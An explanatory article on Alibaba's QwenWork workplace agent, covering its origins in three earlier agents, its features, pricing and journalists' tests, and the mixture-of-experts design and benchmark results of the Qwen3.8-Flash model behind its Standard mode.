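# Qwen3.8-Flash and the Standard mode in Alibaba's QwenWork

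## Alibaba's models and office agents before August 2026

QwenWork (千问办公) is a workplace agent from Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company in Hangzhou, China. An agent is a program in which a language model plans steps, uses tools, reads the results and continues until a task is done. Alibaba opened QwenWork for public testing on 3 August 2026. On 26 August, the company added a fast, low-cost model, Qwen3.8-Flash, and gave all users a Standard mode that it said could handle 95% of daily tasks. Alibaba had assembled QwenWork from three of its own agents, QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun, all less than a year old.

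Alibaba's Qwen family of AI models dates from 2023. Some are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, while Alibaba keeps others on its own servers. The company replaces its models quickly. Qwen3.6-Plus came out in April 2026. Qwen3.7-Max was out by May, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fifth in the world and first among Chinese models, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released* (2026). Caixin's *Alibaba Releases New Qwen Model, Consolidates AI Office Tools* (2026) reported that Qwen3.8-Max followed on 3 August with 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than any earlier Qwen model. In January 2026, Alibaba connected the Qwen App, a consumer product separate from QwenWork, to its shopping, payment, travel and map services (Alibaba, 2026).

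DingTalk is Alibaba's workplace messaging and collaboration service. In March 2026 the company said it had more than 20 million organisations and 800 million users, according to eHangzhou's *Alibaba unveils new AI work platform* (2026). A July business column, 连线Insight's *AI办公，阿里得靠“千问办公”换个打法* (2026), reports 23 million organisations but only "over 600 million" users, so the two sources probably count users differently. The organisations matter more for an office agent, because DingTalk already holds their staff accounts, permissions and documents.

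### One office task, step by step

Suppose a manager asks an agent to read a spreadsheet of last month's sales in eight shops and write a one-page summary. The agent's language model cannot open the spreadsheet. It takes in and produces tokens, which are pieces of text. In English, a token is usually three or four letters or one word, by Alibaba Cloud's rule of thumb. The harness does the rest. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, files, memory and rules. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites a sentence in which Anthropic makes the same distinction for its programming agent, calling Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it.

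The harness first sends the model the manager's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a short plan and a tool call, which is a structured text command to open the spreadsheet. The harness opens it and sends back the contents. The model then writes a small script to add up the sales per shop, the harness runs it, and the model checks the result against the total in the file. If the two differ, the model looks for the mistake. Once they match, it writes the summary, the harness saves the summary as a document, and one last call produces a message telling the manager where to find it.

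The model keeps no memory between these calls, so the harness sends the history again every time. With made-up but plausible numbers, including 4,000 tokens for the spreadsheet, the job looks like this:

| Call | What the model produces | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan, and a request to open the spreadsheet | 3,000 | 200 |
| 2 | Script that adds up sales per shop | 7,200 | 300 |
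| 3 | Check against the total in the file | 7,700 | 200 |
| 4 | Text of the summary | 8,000 | 700 |
| 5 | Message to the manager | 8,800 | 100 |

That makes 36,200 tokens, of which the model wrote 1,500. The model read the spreadsheet four times. If the manager had pasted the spreadsheet into a chat window and asked for a summary, the exchange would have taken about 4,800 tokens.

The gap widens with longer jobs. If the first call has c input tokens and each round adds about a tokens to the history, n calls use nc + an(n − 1)/2 input tokens in total. Once the history outgrows the opening instructions, doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the total input. The history must also fit in the context window, the number of tokens a model can process at once. Alibaba Cloud (2026) gave Qwen3.6-Plus a window of 1 million tokens. The sales summary needs far fewer, but a job that reads hundreds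 of long documents could reach the limit.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the effect in programming. They ran eight models on 500 software repairs, four times each, and found that the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, mainly because of input tokens. They call the growth in input exponential, though the sum above gives a quadratic if rounds are of similar size. More spending did not reliably improve accuracy, which rose a little from the cheapest of a model's four attempts at a repair to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

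A sales summary will cost less than 1,200 chats, because software repair usually involves many more files and rounds. *WildClawBench* (2026), a test that used the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, includes tasks closer to office work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed a calendar-scheduling task perfectly with 16 tool calls, in a little over six minutes, for $1.40. On a bibliography task, it made 80 tool calls and scored zero, and the run cost $3.93. These are single runs with an expensive model, and the amounts could easily differ on another day, but they give an idea of what a small office job involves.

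The harness affects quality as well as cost. On the everyday tasks in *ShellBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 4.3 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the Pi harness but 7.6 points lower in Claude Code. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and nobody can infer QwenWork's performance from a test of the model alone.

Alibaba charges office workers in credits, which combine the number of tokens with the price of the model. Qwen Cloud's *AI token subscriptions*, the price page of another Alibaba service, has a worked example in which one request to Qwen3.6-Plus with 8,349 new input tokens, 40,794 cached tokens and 573 output tokens costs about 3.18 credits. Cached tokens are the repeated history, which the provider has already processed and stored. The example implies that they cost a tenth as much as new input tokens, while output tokens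 cost six times as much as new input. Without the discount on cached tokens, the same request would cost about 10.5 credits.

The value of a credit differs across Alibaba's products. On that service, $30 buys 25,000 credits. Extra credits for QoderWork cost $0.02 each, about 17 times as much. Alibaba Cloud's *AI That Delivers Results* puts a quick brief in QoderWork at 5 to 10 credits, an investor presentation at 15 to 30 and a full market analysis at 40 to 80, or between 10 cents and $1.60 at that price. The model tier for routine work costs about 0.3 times the normal rate, and the top tier about 1.6 times. Using the routine tier instead of the top tier for ordinary jobs can therefore cut the bill by a factor of five, provided the cheaper model gets them right.

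### QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun

QoderWork grew out of Qoder, a coding agent. An Alibaba group called Q-Team began exploring coding agents in early 2025 and released Qoder that August, according to the Huxiu report *独家丨阿里两个秘密小组与悟空重组，目标并不是WorkBuddy* (苗, 2026). Ding Yu, who runs Qoder, explained the move from code to office work in July 2026, in remarks that Fudan University (2026) published. Ding argued that coding agents can develop into general ones because code offers good data and fairly clear feedback on whether something works.

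Alibaba started an invitation-only test of QoderWork on 30 January 2026 and opened it to all Mac and Windows users on 3 March, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba fully opens desktop AI agent QoderWork to boost workplace productivity* (2026). It works on the user's computer, where it can edit Word and Excel files, fill in web forms, click through desktop programs and run jobs on a schedule. Users can also add skills, which are saved procedures the agent can reuse. When it opened in March, it already had two model tiers, a standard one for light tasks and a flagship one for harder ones.

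Alibaba promised more privacy than the product provided. Launch coverage reported that all operations ran locally and no data went to the cloud, and Alibaba Cloud tells business customers that nothing leaves their network. But Qoder explains in its documentation that only file operations run locally. The text the model needs for a task goes to the model's provider. Users choose which folders the agent may open, and it must ask before opening others.

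Alibaba unveiled Wukong on 17 March 2026 as an enterprise platform that could coordinate several agents to edit documents, complete approval forms, transcribe meetings and do research, within the access limits a company sets (Alibaba, 2026). DingTalk's staff developed Wukong and rebuilt DingTalk's functions as text commands and programming interfaces, so that agents could call them directly instead of using on-screen buttons.

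There is some evidence that such a change helps. *AOHP* (2026) compared the same agent on ordinary Android and on a version adapted for agents, with shortcuts to files and simpler access to the screen. On the 11 tasks that the agent completed on both, its token use fell from 7.1 million to 3.4 million. However, this was a small sample on a phone system, and Wukong had problems despite its good interface. Alibaba employees complained that it confused adding to a DingTalk document with overwriting it, and that pictures disappeared during edits, according to press reports cited by 连线Insight. Wukong was still in invitation-only testing when Alibaba announced it, and Chinese reporters were calling it half-finished in July.

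MuleRun opened on 16 September 2025 as a marketplace for ready-made agents, or "Mules", each of which worked in a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a remote server (Wu, 2025, *MuleRun*). In March 2026 it relaunched as a personal AI worker with its own browser, email, messaging and permanent file storage (MuleRun, 2026). Because it ran remotely, it could keep working after the user had switched off the laptop. Most of its customers were outside China. Chen Yusen led the team behind it. He wanted agents to rely first on standard operating procedures and only second on the model's own judgement, according to the technology site 智东西 in *突发！阿里AI产线大整合，92年陈宇森统管三大Agent* (2026).

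### The merger under Chen Yusen

In June 2026 Chen Yusen, then in his early thirties, replaced founder Chen Hang as DingTalk's chief executive. He quickly combined the development teams of Wukong and MuleRun. On 2 July Alibaba confirmed that it was merging QoderWork with Wukong and MuleRun, and promised that existing users would keep all their rights. Caixin's *Alibaba Streamlines AI Work Tools as Competition Mounts* (2026) reported the consolidation the next day and linked it to DingTalk's loss of ground to products from Tencent and ByteDance. *阿里将推出千问办公，旗下三款智能体合并* (吴, 2026), published in the magazine *Caijing* on 21 July, gave the new product's name. *China’s ByteDance, Alibaba Merge AI Office Tools in Push to Commercialize AI* (Chen and Lv, 2026) dates the merger itself to 27 July. On 3 August Alibaba (2026) named all three agents as the basis of QwenWork.

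Reporters disagree about how much of the old software survived. 吴 and the Yicai reporters describe QoderWork as the foundation, with abilities from MuleRun and Wukong added. 吴 says QoderWork was chosen because it had the most users and the best reputation of the three. 苗 writes that Alibaba built a new product from the technology of all three. Alibaba's own phrase, "core capabilities", fits either version. Alibaba meant to combine QoderWork's access to the desktop, MuleRun's machines in the cloud and Wukong's connection to a company's data and staff through DingTalk.

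By then the three products overlapped. An Alibaba employee told 吴 that separate teams had built similar agents after OpenClaw appeared at the start of 2026, spreading scarce computing power and developers across them. 苗 plays down the rivalry, saying that the teams started in early 2025 with different users in mind and that their products grew alike only later. MuleRun was open months before OpenClaw, which supports 苗's account of the origins. But the products overlapped in both accounts, and having three names for similar products cannot have helped customers. Qwen was the AI brand that people in China already associated with Alibaba.

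OpenClaw had suddenly become popular, and through it people outside the technology world had seen an agent finish a whole task. Computer Weekly's *Alibaba joins AI agent race with Wukong launch* describes how large suppliers then rushed out versions for business. Tencent soon had WorkBuddy, QClaw and Marvis, and ByteDance had TRAE Work and Coze.

Curiosity about general-purpose "Claw" products did not lead to regular use. They averaged only 600,000 to 700,000 monthly users from April to June 2026, and growth dropped sharply in June, according to figures from the analytics firm QuestMobile cited in *千问办公多端月活第一背后* (徐 and 周, 2026). AI office products as a whole had more than 100 million. 徐 and 周 think that an agent for everything gave people no particular reason to open it each day and was separate from the software they already used for work. Giving it access to files and company data also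 carried security risks. Many corporate projects never got beyond a trial.

Their article is friendly to QwenWork, and its diagnosis suits an agent that runs inside DingTalk. Still, desktop visits to office agents roughly tripled during the first half of 2026, to more than 60 million in June, according to a count by the research firm Analysys that 苗 cites. Visits and users are different measures, but together they suggest that people wanted agents for work and had little use for another general-purpose app.

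So companies moved their agents into the platforms people already used for work. Tencent concentrated its resources on WorkBuddy, and on 30 July ByteDance announced that it would merge the product teams of its office platform Feishu and its AI assistant Doubao. Companies also had a financial motive, according to the industry analyst Zhang Shule, who told Chen and Lv that technology companies needed to connect their models to their own workplace platforms to reach businesses that pay for office software.

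Alibaba put QwenWork and DingTalk into one business unit under Chen Yusen. People who know DingTalk told 吴 that combining the products would be easier than combining the teams behind them. Management seems to have taken this into account. 苗 reports that, in the short term, it would judge the unit more on how well the agent worked and met companies' actual needs than on the number of users.

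## What users could ask QwenWork to do in August 2026

When public testing began in China on 3 August 2026, people could use QwenWork in a web browser, where it ran in the cloud, or install a desktop program that had direct access to their computer. They typed a request in ordinary language, and QwenWork produced a file or web page or acted in another program. Yicai's *阿里“千问办公”开启公测，将推出国际版* (2026) described QwenWork's connection to DingTalk at launch as preliminary, and Alibaba promised that QwenWork would soon be available inside DingTalk's desktop and mobile versions.

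The technology site ifanr tried the desktop program on launch day and described it in *实测千问办公* (2026). The left side of the window showed past tasks and menus for skills, scheduled jobs, messaging channels and connectors, which linked the agent to other programs and data. The conversation was in the middle. The right side showed a list of steps, which the agent ticked off as it worked, and the files it had produced. As in QoderWork, the user picked the folder in which the agent could read documents, create new ones and run commands. The messaging channels included Feishu and WeChat as well as Alibaba's chat service, DingTalk, so a company did not have to use DingTalk.

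ifanr first asked what was filling up a Mac. QwenWork scanned the disk and returned an illustrated page, which listed phone backups, photos and WeChat data as the three largest items. It separated caches that the owner could delete at once from application data to check first and personal files that only the owner could judge.

An agent with this much access can also destroy work, so QwenWork asked for permission before running risky commands. When asking to delete a file, it showed the file's name, a notice that the deletion would be permanent and a description of what would happen next. Its request to force a process to stop, which could have lost unsaved data, was much less helpful because it identified the process only by its number, 45499. ifanr could not tell which application that was or why it had to close, and most office workers would have had to guess.

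### Web pages and applications

QwenWork writes code for people who do not program. Alibaba said it could turn an idea into a working web application, with a domain and a database included. The domain gives the application an address that other people can visit, and the database keeps what they enter, such as orders or bookings, after they close the page. These services matter because someone without technical knowledge may get a web page from a chatbot but not know how to put it online.

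The launch tests mostly covered the pages themselves. ifanr got a tidy sales dashboard for a fictional shop and a small flying game with a working score and rough graphics. *千问办公悄悄上线！实测7分钟做好财报PPT* (智东西, 2026) describes a larger test, run a week before the public test, in which QwenWork was asked to build a whole online electronics shop. It delivered a site with eight illustrated products, search, filters, a basket, coupons, delivery and payment options, and an order confirmation page. The job took 68 minutes, mainly because of the product pictures, and for a while the testers thought it would fail. They praised the design and the way the pages responded, but did not report whether the shop saved orders in a database, which it would need to do to be a working application rather than a mock-up.

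Harder projects could go wrong several times. *Qwen3.8，是千问办公的“塞尔达”吗？* (象先志, 2026) mentions a tester who asked for a 3D rocket simulation. The agent hit three errors in two hours before it produced something usable.

Alibaba's product for programmers is Qoder. The Chinese edition includes a code editor, a plugin for JetBrains programming software, a command-line version and automatic code completion, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Billing Description*. Qoder users work on the code itself, often in a large existing project, and need to understand the changes, while QwenWork users describe a page and judge what appears on the screen. The products overlap because Qoder's paid plans also include scheduled tasks, browser automation and workbenches for writing, slides and design. Qoder has its own credits and prices, from 59 to 559 yuan a month for individuals.

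### Documents, tables, slides and messages

Some of QwenWork's best results came from making slides. 智东西 gave it the quarterly report of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and asked for a presentation with charts. The agent split the job into six parts: extracting the data, writing a script to generate the slides, running it, checking the file, fixing faults and delivering the result. Seven minutes later the testers had 12 slides and 11 charts that they could edit. They compared the main figures with Alphabet's report and found no obvious errors.

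ifanr made the task vaguer by inventing a desk lamp and asking for a product launch. QwenWork proposed an outline, let the user choose a visual style and produced 11 slides that did not all follow the same template. It then offered to look for overflowing text, faulty pictures and contradictions between slides. Since the lamp was fictional, this was a test of presentation and consistency more than of accuracy.

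There is less evidence about written documents. In 骁云's *千问办公实测* (2026), QwenWork took about 40 seconds to produce a report of roughly 2,000 characters on China's smart-home market, with a table of brands' market shares and a summary of consumer preferences. When asked for more data, it added percentages and survey sources. 骁云 considered the report good enough for a first draft but does not mention checking the figures, which anyone using it at work would need to do.

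Tables are easier to check. 骁云 uploaded 500 sales records and asked for totals by region, each region's share, the three best salespeople and a bar chart. QwenWork returned the totals and the names, but 骁云 described the chart as a pie chart. It then correctly answered a follow-up request for one region's sales by product category, with average prices. 骁云 needed no spreadsheet formulas, which is probably the main attraction for people who rarely use them.

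骁云 argues that office agents have usually written the report but left a person to send it, assign the work and book the meeting. QwenWork's connection to DingTalk was supposed to let the agent do these things too. In one test, the agent read about 400 messages from five days of a product team's group chat and wrote a weekly report listing each day's conclusions, points of disagreement and the tasks each person had taken on. When told to remind a colleague about a customer's question, it sent the reminder through DingTalk.

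Scheduling worked similarly. 骁云 asked for a Friday afternoon meeting with two colleagues, and QwenWork checked all three calendars, created the meeting and sent the invitations. Afterwards it produced minutes listing decisions, open questions, and tasks with owners and deadlines. Alibaba also promised that users would be able to create documents and send email without leaving DingTalk. 骁云 writes very favourably about QwenWork and reminds readers to collect their free credits, but a reader with a DingTalk account could repeat the tests.

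智东西 had mixed results using QwenWork with ByteDance's Feishu. QwenWork summarised a podcast in two minutes, asked for permission to use Feishu, created a document there and sent it. The testers then asked for an article, which needed a human editor. When QwenWork converted the article into a Feishu document, all the text turned into unreadable characters.

QwenWork also generated images, video and audio, so users did not have to switch between AI tools. For the invented lamp, ifanr used it to make pictures of packaging, a gift box and accessories, and then to rearrange them into six vertical images for social media.

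These were all single attempts by journalists, and most used Qwen3.8-Max or its preview version, Alibaba's strongest model at the time. An office worker on a cheaper setting could have had a different experience.

### Saving a procedure as a skill

An accountant who has explained to an agent how the monthly report should look can save the explanation as a skill and reuse it each month. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Skills*, which covers the Chinese edition of QoderWork, a skill sets out the steps, the format of the result and the details that need attention, and the agent follows it whenever a later request matches.

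紫牛新闻's *阿里“千问办公”开启公测* (2026) explains the idea with a hypothetical law firm of 20 people. A senior lawyer works with QwenWork over many rounds to complete a due-diligence report on a company before a merger, then saves the whole process as a skill for the organisation. A new colleague with a similar case runs the skill, picks one of its paths and receives a report without asking the senior lawyer about each step. In a real firm, somebody would still have to notice when a case differed from the one used to create the skill.

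Users could start with one of QwenWork's "expert kits", which bundled skills for a profession such as product design, investment research or contract management. The marketing kit that ifanr installed had eight skills and one data connection. When it wrote advertising text for the lamp, it checked for superlatives and absolute claims that could break China's advertising law.

Written instructions are often too loose for work inside a company's own software. Alibaba Cloud's *Develop and use SKILLs in Qwen Work* warns that agents make mistakes in such software, get stuck in long, fruitless attempts, and consume tokens even on tasks they have done before. An error in a customs declaration or a product listing can cost the company money. The guide recommends combining skills with robotic process automation (RPA), in which a fixed script makes the same clicks and entries every time.

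Its example is a daily sales report for a business with shops on several platforms:

1. A developer writes two scripts. The first takes a date and collects the products, units sold, prices and number of favourites from each shop. The second submits the finished report.
2. The developer publishes both as tools that an agent can call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software.
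3. A language model drafts the skill from the descriptions of the tools. A person checks the draft, and the system runs a security check before publication.
4. The employee adds the tools under QwenWork's connectors and installs the skill from a link.
5. From then on, the employee asks for the sales analysis of a given day, and QwenWork collects the data, analyses it and files the report.

The language model is now needed mainly for the analysis. Without the scripts, it would have to look at each page of each shop and decide where to click, using more tokens at every step. The scripts avoid most of that token use and repeat the routine part the same way each day. But somebody has to write them and update them when a shop changes its website. This takes far more effort than saving a successful conversation, so it makes sense only for jobs that come up often.

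On 12 August Alibaba added a skill library for organisations. DoNews reported that one person could now create a skill for everyone in the company to use. The law firm in the launch example would need such a library. A mistake in a shared skill can reach every department, so companies have good reason to decide who may publish to the library.

### Plans, credits and the four tiers

Alibaba charged for QwenWork with a subscription plus credits, and offered separate editions for individuals and enterprises. 智东西 and 钟 (2026), in *阿里千问办公开启公测，整合三大Agent产品瞄准企业级市场*, give the same main prices:

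| Plan | Monthly price | Reported credits |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 yuan | 2,000 on registration, plus daily credits during the launch |
| Individual standard | 78 yuan | 2,000 a month |
| Individual premium | 158 yuan | No figure |
| Enterprise standard | 198 yuan per user | No figure |
| Enterprise flagship | By quotation | No figure |

Neither report gives the credit allowance for the premium or enterprise plans, so they don't show whether these plans were better value. The 78 yuan price was a limited-time offer for monthly auto-renewing subscriptions. 象先志 listed the two individual plans at 98 and 198 yuan on 6 August. Those may be the undiscounted prices, but the article does not explain the difference. The consumer Qwen app introduced its own paid office plans on 11 August, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen app introduces paid office assistant plans* (2026).

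The registration credits were valid for 90 days. During the first week, individual users could also collect 500 to 2,000 credits a day by logging in, according to 紫牛新闻. ifanr received 600 a day.

A subscriber would have found it hard to predict how many credits a job would use. The standard plan cost 78 yuan a month and included 2,000 credits. 智东西 used about 1,000 credits, worth 39 yuan, on a presentation, a podcast summary, an article and an online shop. ifanr asked for more pieces of work and had about 1,646 credits left, so it had spent roughly 950 if it had collected one daily bonus. The rocket simulation alone used 2,000 credits, a full month's allowance.

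象先志 objects that customers also can't tell afterwards how their credits were spent. The person who ordered the rocket simulation could see the finished page and the empty balance, but not how many credits had gone on useful work and how many on the three errors. Suppliers of ordinary software pay to repair their own faults, but when an agent fails and tries again, the customer pays for the extra attempts unless the supplier refunds them. Customers therefore have reason to care as much about reliability as about the price of a credit.

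Users could limit the cost by choosing a cheaper model. At launch QwenWork had four model tiers (Economy, Basic, Advanced and Flagship), and Alibaba advised users to choose based on the task's difficulty. Subscribers could use Economy free for a limited time. Qwen3.8 was available to individuals as a separate, highlighted option. In the menu that 象先志 saw, Qwen3.8-Max was the only model listed by name, and the tiers were listed without the models they used.

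Users had to choose a tier themselves, which was difficult. An office worker who wants a contract summarized may not know whether the job needs Basic or Advanced, and the wrong choice either wastes credits or gives a worse result. Alibaba's launch announcement did not explain how much more the higher tiers cost or which tasks suited each one. Alibaba replaced the tiers with two modes, Standard and Advanced, after little more than three weeks, as TechNode's *Alibaba’s QwenWork adds Qwen3.8-Flash with a new Standard mode* (2026) reported.

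### The international edition

Alibaba opened a public test of QwenWork to individuals and companies outside China on 26 August. They could use a web version and a PC program from the first day, according to Yicai's *阿里“千问办公”国际版开启公测* (2026). Alibaba was targeting Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, according to FutureCIO's *Alibaba unveils QwenWork International Edition* (2026).

The international edition began with English and simplified Chinese, and Alibaba planned to add traditional Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and other languages. People could register with a Google account or an email address, and companies could link QwenWork to their other workplace software through connectors. The main functions were similar to those in China. QwenWork could handle office documents, research and scheduling, work with local files, generate images, video and audio, and build web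 applications that users could put online without writing code or setting up a server.

The desktop version also had a memory feature called Awareness, which kept a user's preferences, working style and earlier context between sessions so that the user did not have to explain them again. It was off by default, and users could turn it on or off at any time, according to FutureCIO. That choice matters in an office because the earlier context may include a client's contract or a colleague's salary.

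## Qwen3.8-Flash, the model released on 26 August 2026

On the day the international edition opened, Alibaba also released two closely related models. Qwen3.8-Flash runs on Alibaba's own servers, and QwenWork's Standard mode uses a version of it tuned for office work. Anyone can download Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which previews the architecture of Qwen4, the next generation. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models, compares it to Qwen3-Next, which previewed the architecture of Qwen3.5.

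Alibaba published a detailed technical report on Flash-Next but disclosed much less about how Flash works internally. The Flash-Next report is therefore the best guide to why Flash is cheap.

### Mixture of experts

Flash-Next uses a design called a mixture of experts. Its main network has 125 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion of them per token, according to the Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). An ordinary "dense" language model uses nearly all of its parameters for every token.

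The model represents each token as a list of 2,560 numbers, which 48 layers adjust in turn. Each layer contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the ten with the highest scores. One further expert handles every token. The division of labour among the experts emerges during training, without anyone assigning them subjects such as law or accounting.

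*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) counts 120.8 billion parameters in the model's experts, of which there are 512 in each layer. Each token uses ten experts per layer, or about 2.4 billion of those parameters. It also uses most of the roughly 4 billion parameters outside the experts, for a total of about 6 billion.

This saves computation but not storage, because the next token may need any expert. The full download is 360 GB, according to lesj0610's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4*.

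Flash-Next also took roughly a ninth as much computation to train as Qwen3.7-Plus, an earlier and larger model that has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token. Flash-Next used about a third as many parameters per token and trained on a third as many tokens. The Qwen Team compared the two on 14 tests before either was trained to follow instructions. Flash-Next scored higher on eight and at most 2.6 points lower on the others.

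A training run of this size can also go wrong and waste expensive computing time. To reduce the risk, the Qwen Team widened the channel that carries results from layer to layer into four branches, with gates that control what each layer reads. They then tested smaller models at four times the best learning rate, so each training step changed the parameters far more than it should. The older design had 183 sudden jumps in error per 10,000 steps, and the new one, which also used a different training algorithm, had none.

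### A lookup table for short sequences

Flash-Next has another 51 billion parameters in an embedding table for n-grams, which here are sequences of two or three tokens. When "Kong" follows "Hong", the model calculates an address from the pair, fetches the list of numbers stored there and mixes it into its representation of "Kong". The model can then get information about the whole name without working it out from the separate words.

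The table has 20 million entries. A vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens allows over 60 billion possible pairs, so many sequences must share an entry. The model calculates several addresses for each sequence, and a gate controls how much of the result it uses in each context. Both should limit confusion between sequences that share an entry.

Looking up an entry takes almost no calculation. The address depends only on the text, so the server can fetch the entry while the first layer is running, in time for the second. The table can therefore sit in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on an AI chip. This moved 47.7 of 115 gibibytes off the chips in the compressed copy that *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes.

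In one of the Qwen Team's experiments, adding a table raised the average score on nine tests from 45.4 to 47.9. But when the team removed experts to make room for the table, keeping the total number of parameters the same, the results did not clearly improve. The table's advantage is that its parameters take little compute to use. Making the table bigger soon stopped helping on most tests. Chinese was an exception, with scores on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, rising from 66.9 without a table to 74.9 with the largest one.

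Flash-Next also has an extra layer that speeds up writing by drafting the next few tokens. The main network checks the whole draft in one pass and keeps the part it accepts. Language models normally produce one token per pass, but with four-token drafts, Flash-Next produced 4.07 on average. The research firm SemiAnalysis considers this the feature with the largest effect on the model's measured throughput.

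### Reading long documents

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. Ordinary attention compares every token with all those before it, so a document ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. This takes a lot of computation for agents, whose history grows with every call.

Flash-Next avoids these comparisons in 36 of its 48 layers. They use a method called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a memory of fixed size, a table of numbers S. Each new token supplies a key k, which works like a label, and a value v to store under it. In simplified form, the update is:

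S(new) = αS + βk(v − v̂)ᵀ

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down the old memory, and v̂ is the value that the scaled memory returns for k. The layer writes only the difference between v and v̂, multiplied by a strength β, which is also between 0 and 1. If the memory already returns the right value, the layer adds nothing. When a similar key arrives with a new value, the layer corrects the old entry instead of adding another one over it.

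A fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long contract, so every fourth layer uses Qwen Sparse Attention, which can still look back at a selection of individual tokens. It groups the text into blocks of four tokens and summarises each block. A small component called the indexer scores the blocks for relevance to the current token, and the layer then reads the 512 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens, plus any tokens left over at the end.

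With a million tokens of text, such a layer reads about 0.2% of them closely. The indexer still scores about 250,000 blocks, so computation still grows with length, but more slowly than with ordinary attention. The Qwen Team measured attention at this length as 7.6 times faster than ordinary attention when reading the input and 4.9 times faster when writing. Those figures cover only the attention step, and the whole model speeds up by less. The gains begin at around 64,000 tokens. The sales summary for eight shops would see little benefit, because none of its calls sent more than 9,000 tokens.

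Flash-Next can read a million tokens, but it gets much worse at finding one item among similar ones as the input grows. On MRCR, a test of retrieving one of eight similar items from a long conversation, it scored 93.0 at 256,000 tokens, 40.5 at 512,000 and 26.4 at a million. The same model with ordinary attention scored only 20.7 at a million, so the sparse design is not the cause. On RULER, another retrieval test, Flash-Next still scored 93.0 between 512,000 and a million tokens. The model would probably be unreliable at picking out the right clause if a user loaded hundreds of similar contracts at once.

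### The downloadable model and the hosted one

In the Flash-Next model card on Hugging Face, Alibaba describes Qwen3.8-Flash as the official version based on Flash-Next. Qwen3.8-Flash adds production features, including built-in tools and a default context window of a million tokens. Flash-Next handles 262,144 tokens by default, and users have to change a setting to extend that to a million.

"Based on" leaves open whether, and how much, Alibaba trained Flash further after making Flash-Next. The two models are closely related, so results for one are good evidence about the other, but customers of the hosted model can't assume it will give the same answers as the other.

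An advantage of Flash-Next is that a company can run it without sending documents to Alibaba. It is released under the Qwen Community License 1.0. Most offices would struggle to run the 360 GB original, but people soon made smaller copies by storing the parameters less precisely. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, tried copies of 72.5 and 78.9 GB on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's desktop computer for AI. Compression this heavy usually causes some loss of quality.

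The hosted model accepts text, images and video and returns text, according to Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.8-flash*. Its context window is exactly 1 million tokens, and an answer can be up to 131,072 tokens long. It can also write out its reasoning before it answers, up to a separate limit of 262,144 tokens. It accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so developers can connect it to programming agents such as Codex and Claude Code. Customers can't train it further on their own data.

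In Beijing, a million tokens of new input cost 0.8 yuan, a million tokens of output 2.7 yuan and a million tokens of cached input 0.1 yuan. Consider an agent job with 1 million input tokens over all its calls, 80% of them cached, and 50,000 output tokens:

| Part of the job | Tokens | Yuan per million | Cost in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 | 0.8 | 0.160 |
| Cached input | 800,000 | 0.1 | 0.080 |
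| Output | 50,000 | 2.7 | 0.135 |
| Total | | | 0.375 |

Without caching, the same job would cost 0.935 yuan. The discount matters more as agents take more steps. On one test of office work, Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for its predecessor, and its input grew fifteenfold, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*.

The sales summary would cost about 0.03 yuan even without caching, or somewhat more if the model wrote out its reasoning. In Singapore, input costs about 37% more than in Beijing and output about 27% more. QwenWork's customers pay in credits, so they don't see these prices directly.

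### Results in coding, computer use and long tasks

Alibaba's benchmark results are for Flash-Next. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF* reprints them, with notes on how Alibaba ran the tests. The table compares some of them with the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a rival Chinese model, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A dash means Alibaba gave no score.

| Test | What the model has to do | Flash-Next | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Opus 4.6 |
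|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix difficult problems in real software projects | 62.5 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Complete software tasks from start to finish | 58.7 | 54.4 | – |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Write a whole software project from a description | 48.1 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a desktop computer | 19.4 | – | – |
| AndroidWorld | Operate an Android phone | 84.5 | – | 62.0 |
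| Toolathlon Verified | Choose and use several tools in the right order | 73.5 | 70.3 | – |
| CoWorkBench | Complete long office tasks, for example in finance and law | 73.9 | 45.1 | 68.2 |
| JobBench | Complete professional job tasks | 55.7 | 41.3 | 36.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete very hard agent tasks | 24.3 | 25.2 | – |

Flash-Next's weak spot is desktop work. It fully completed only 19.4% of the OSWorld tasks, no more than Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller Alibaba model from the same month. It scored 52.3 with credit for partly finished tasks, but someone who asks an agent to fill in and submit a form needs the whole task finished.

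Alibaba's testing choices probably helped Flash-Next on some benchmarks. On DeepSWE, Alibaba ran each model in two harnesses and reported the better score. CoWorkBench is Alibaba's own test, so outsiders can't easily check the result most relevant to QwenWork. On SWE-bench Pro, Alibaba corrected faulty tasks and tested the models again, but used the already published score for Opus 4.6. Flash-Next's nine-point lead over Opus is therefore the difference between scores on two versions of the test.

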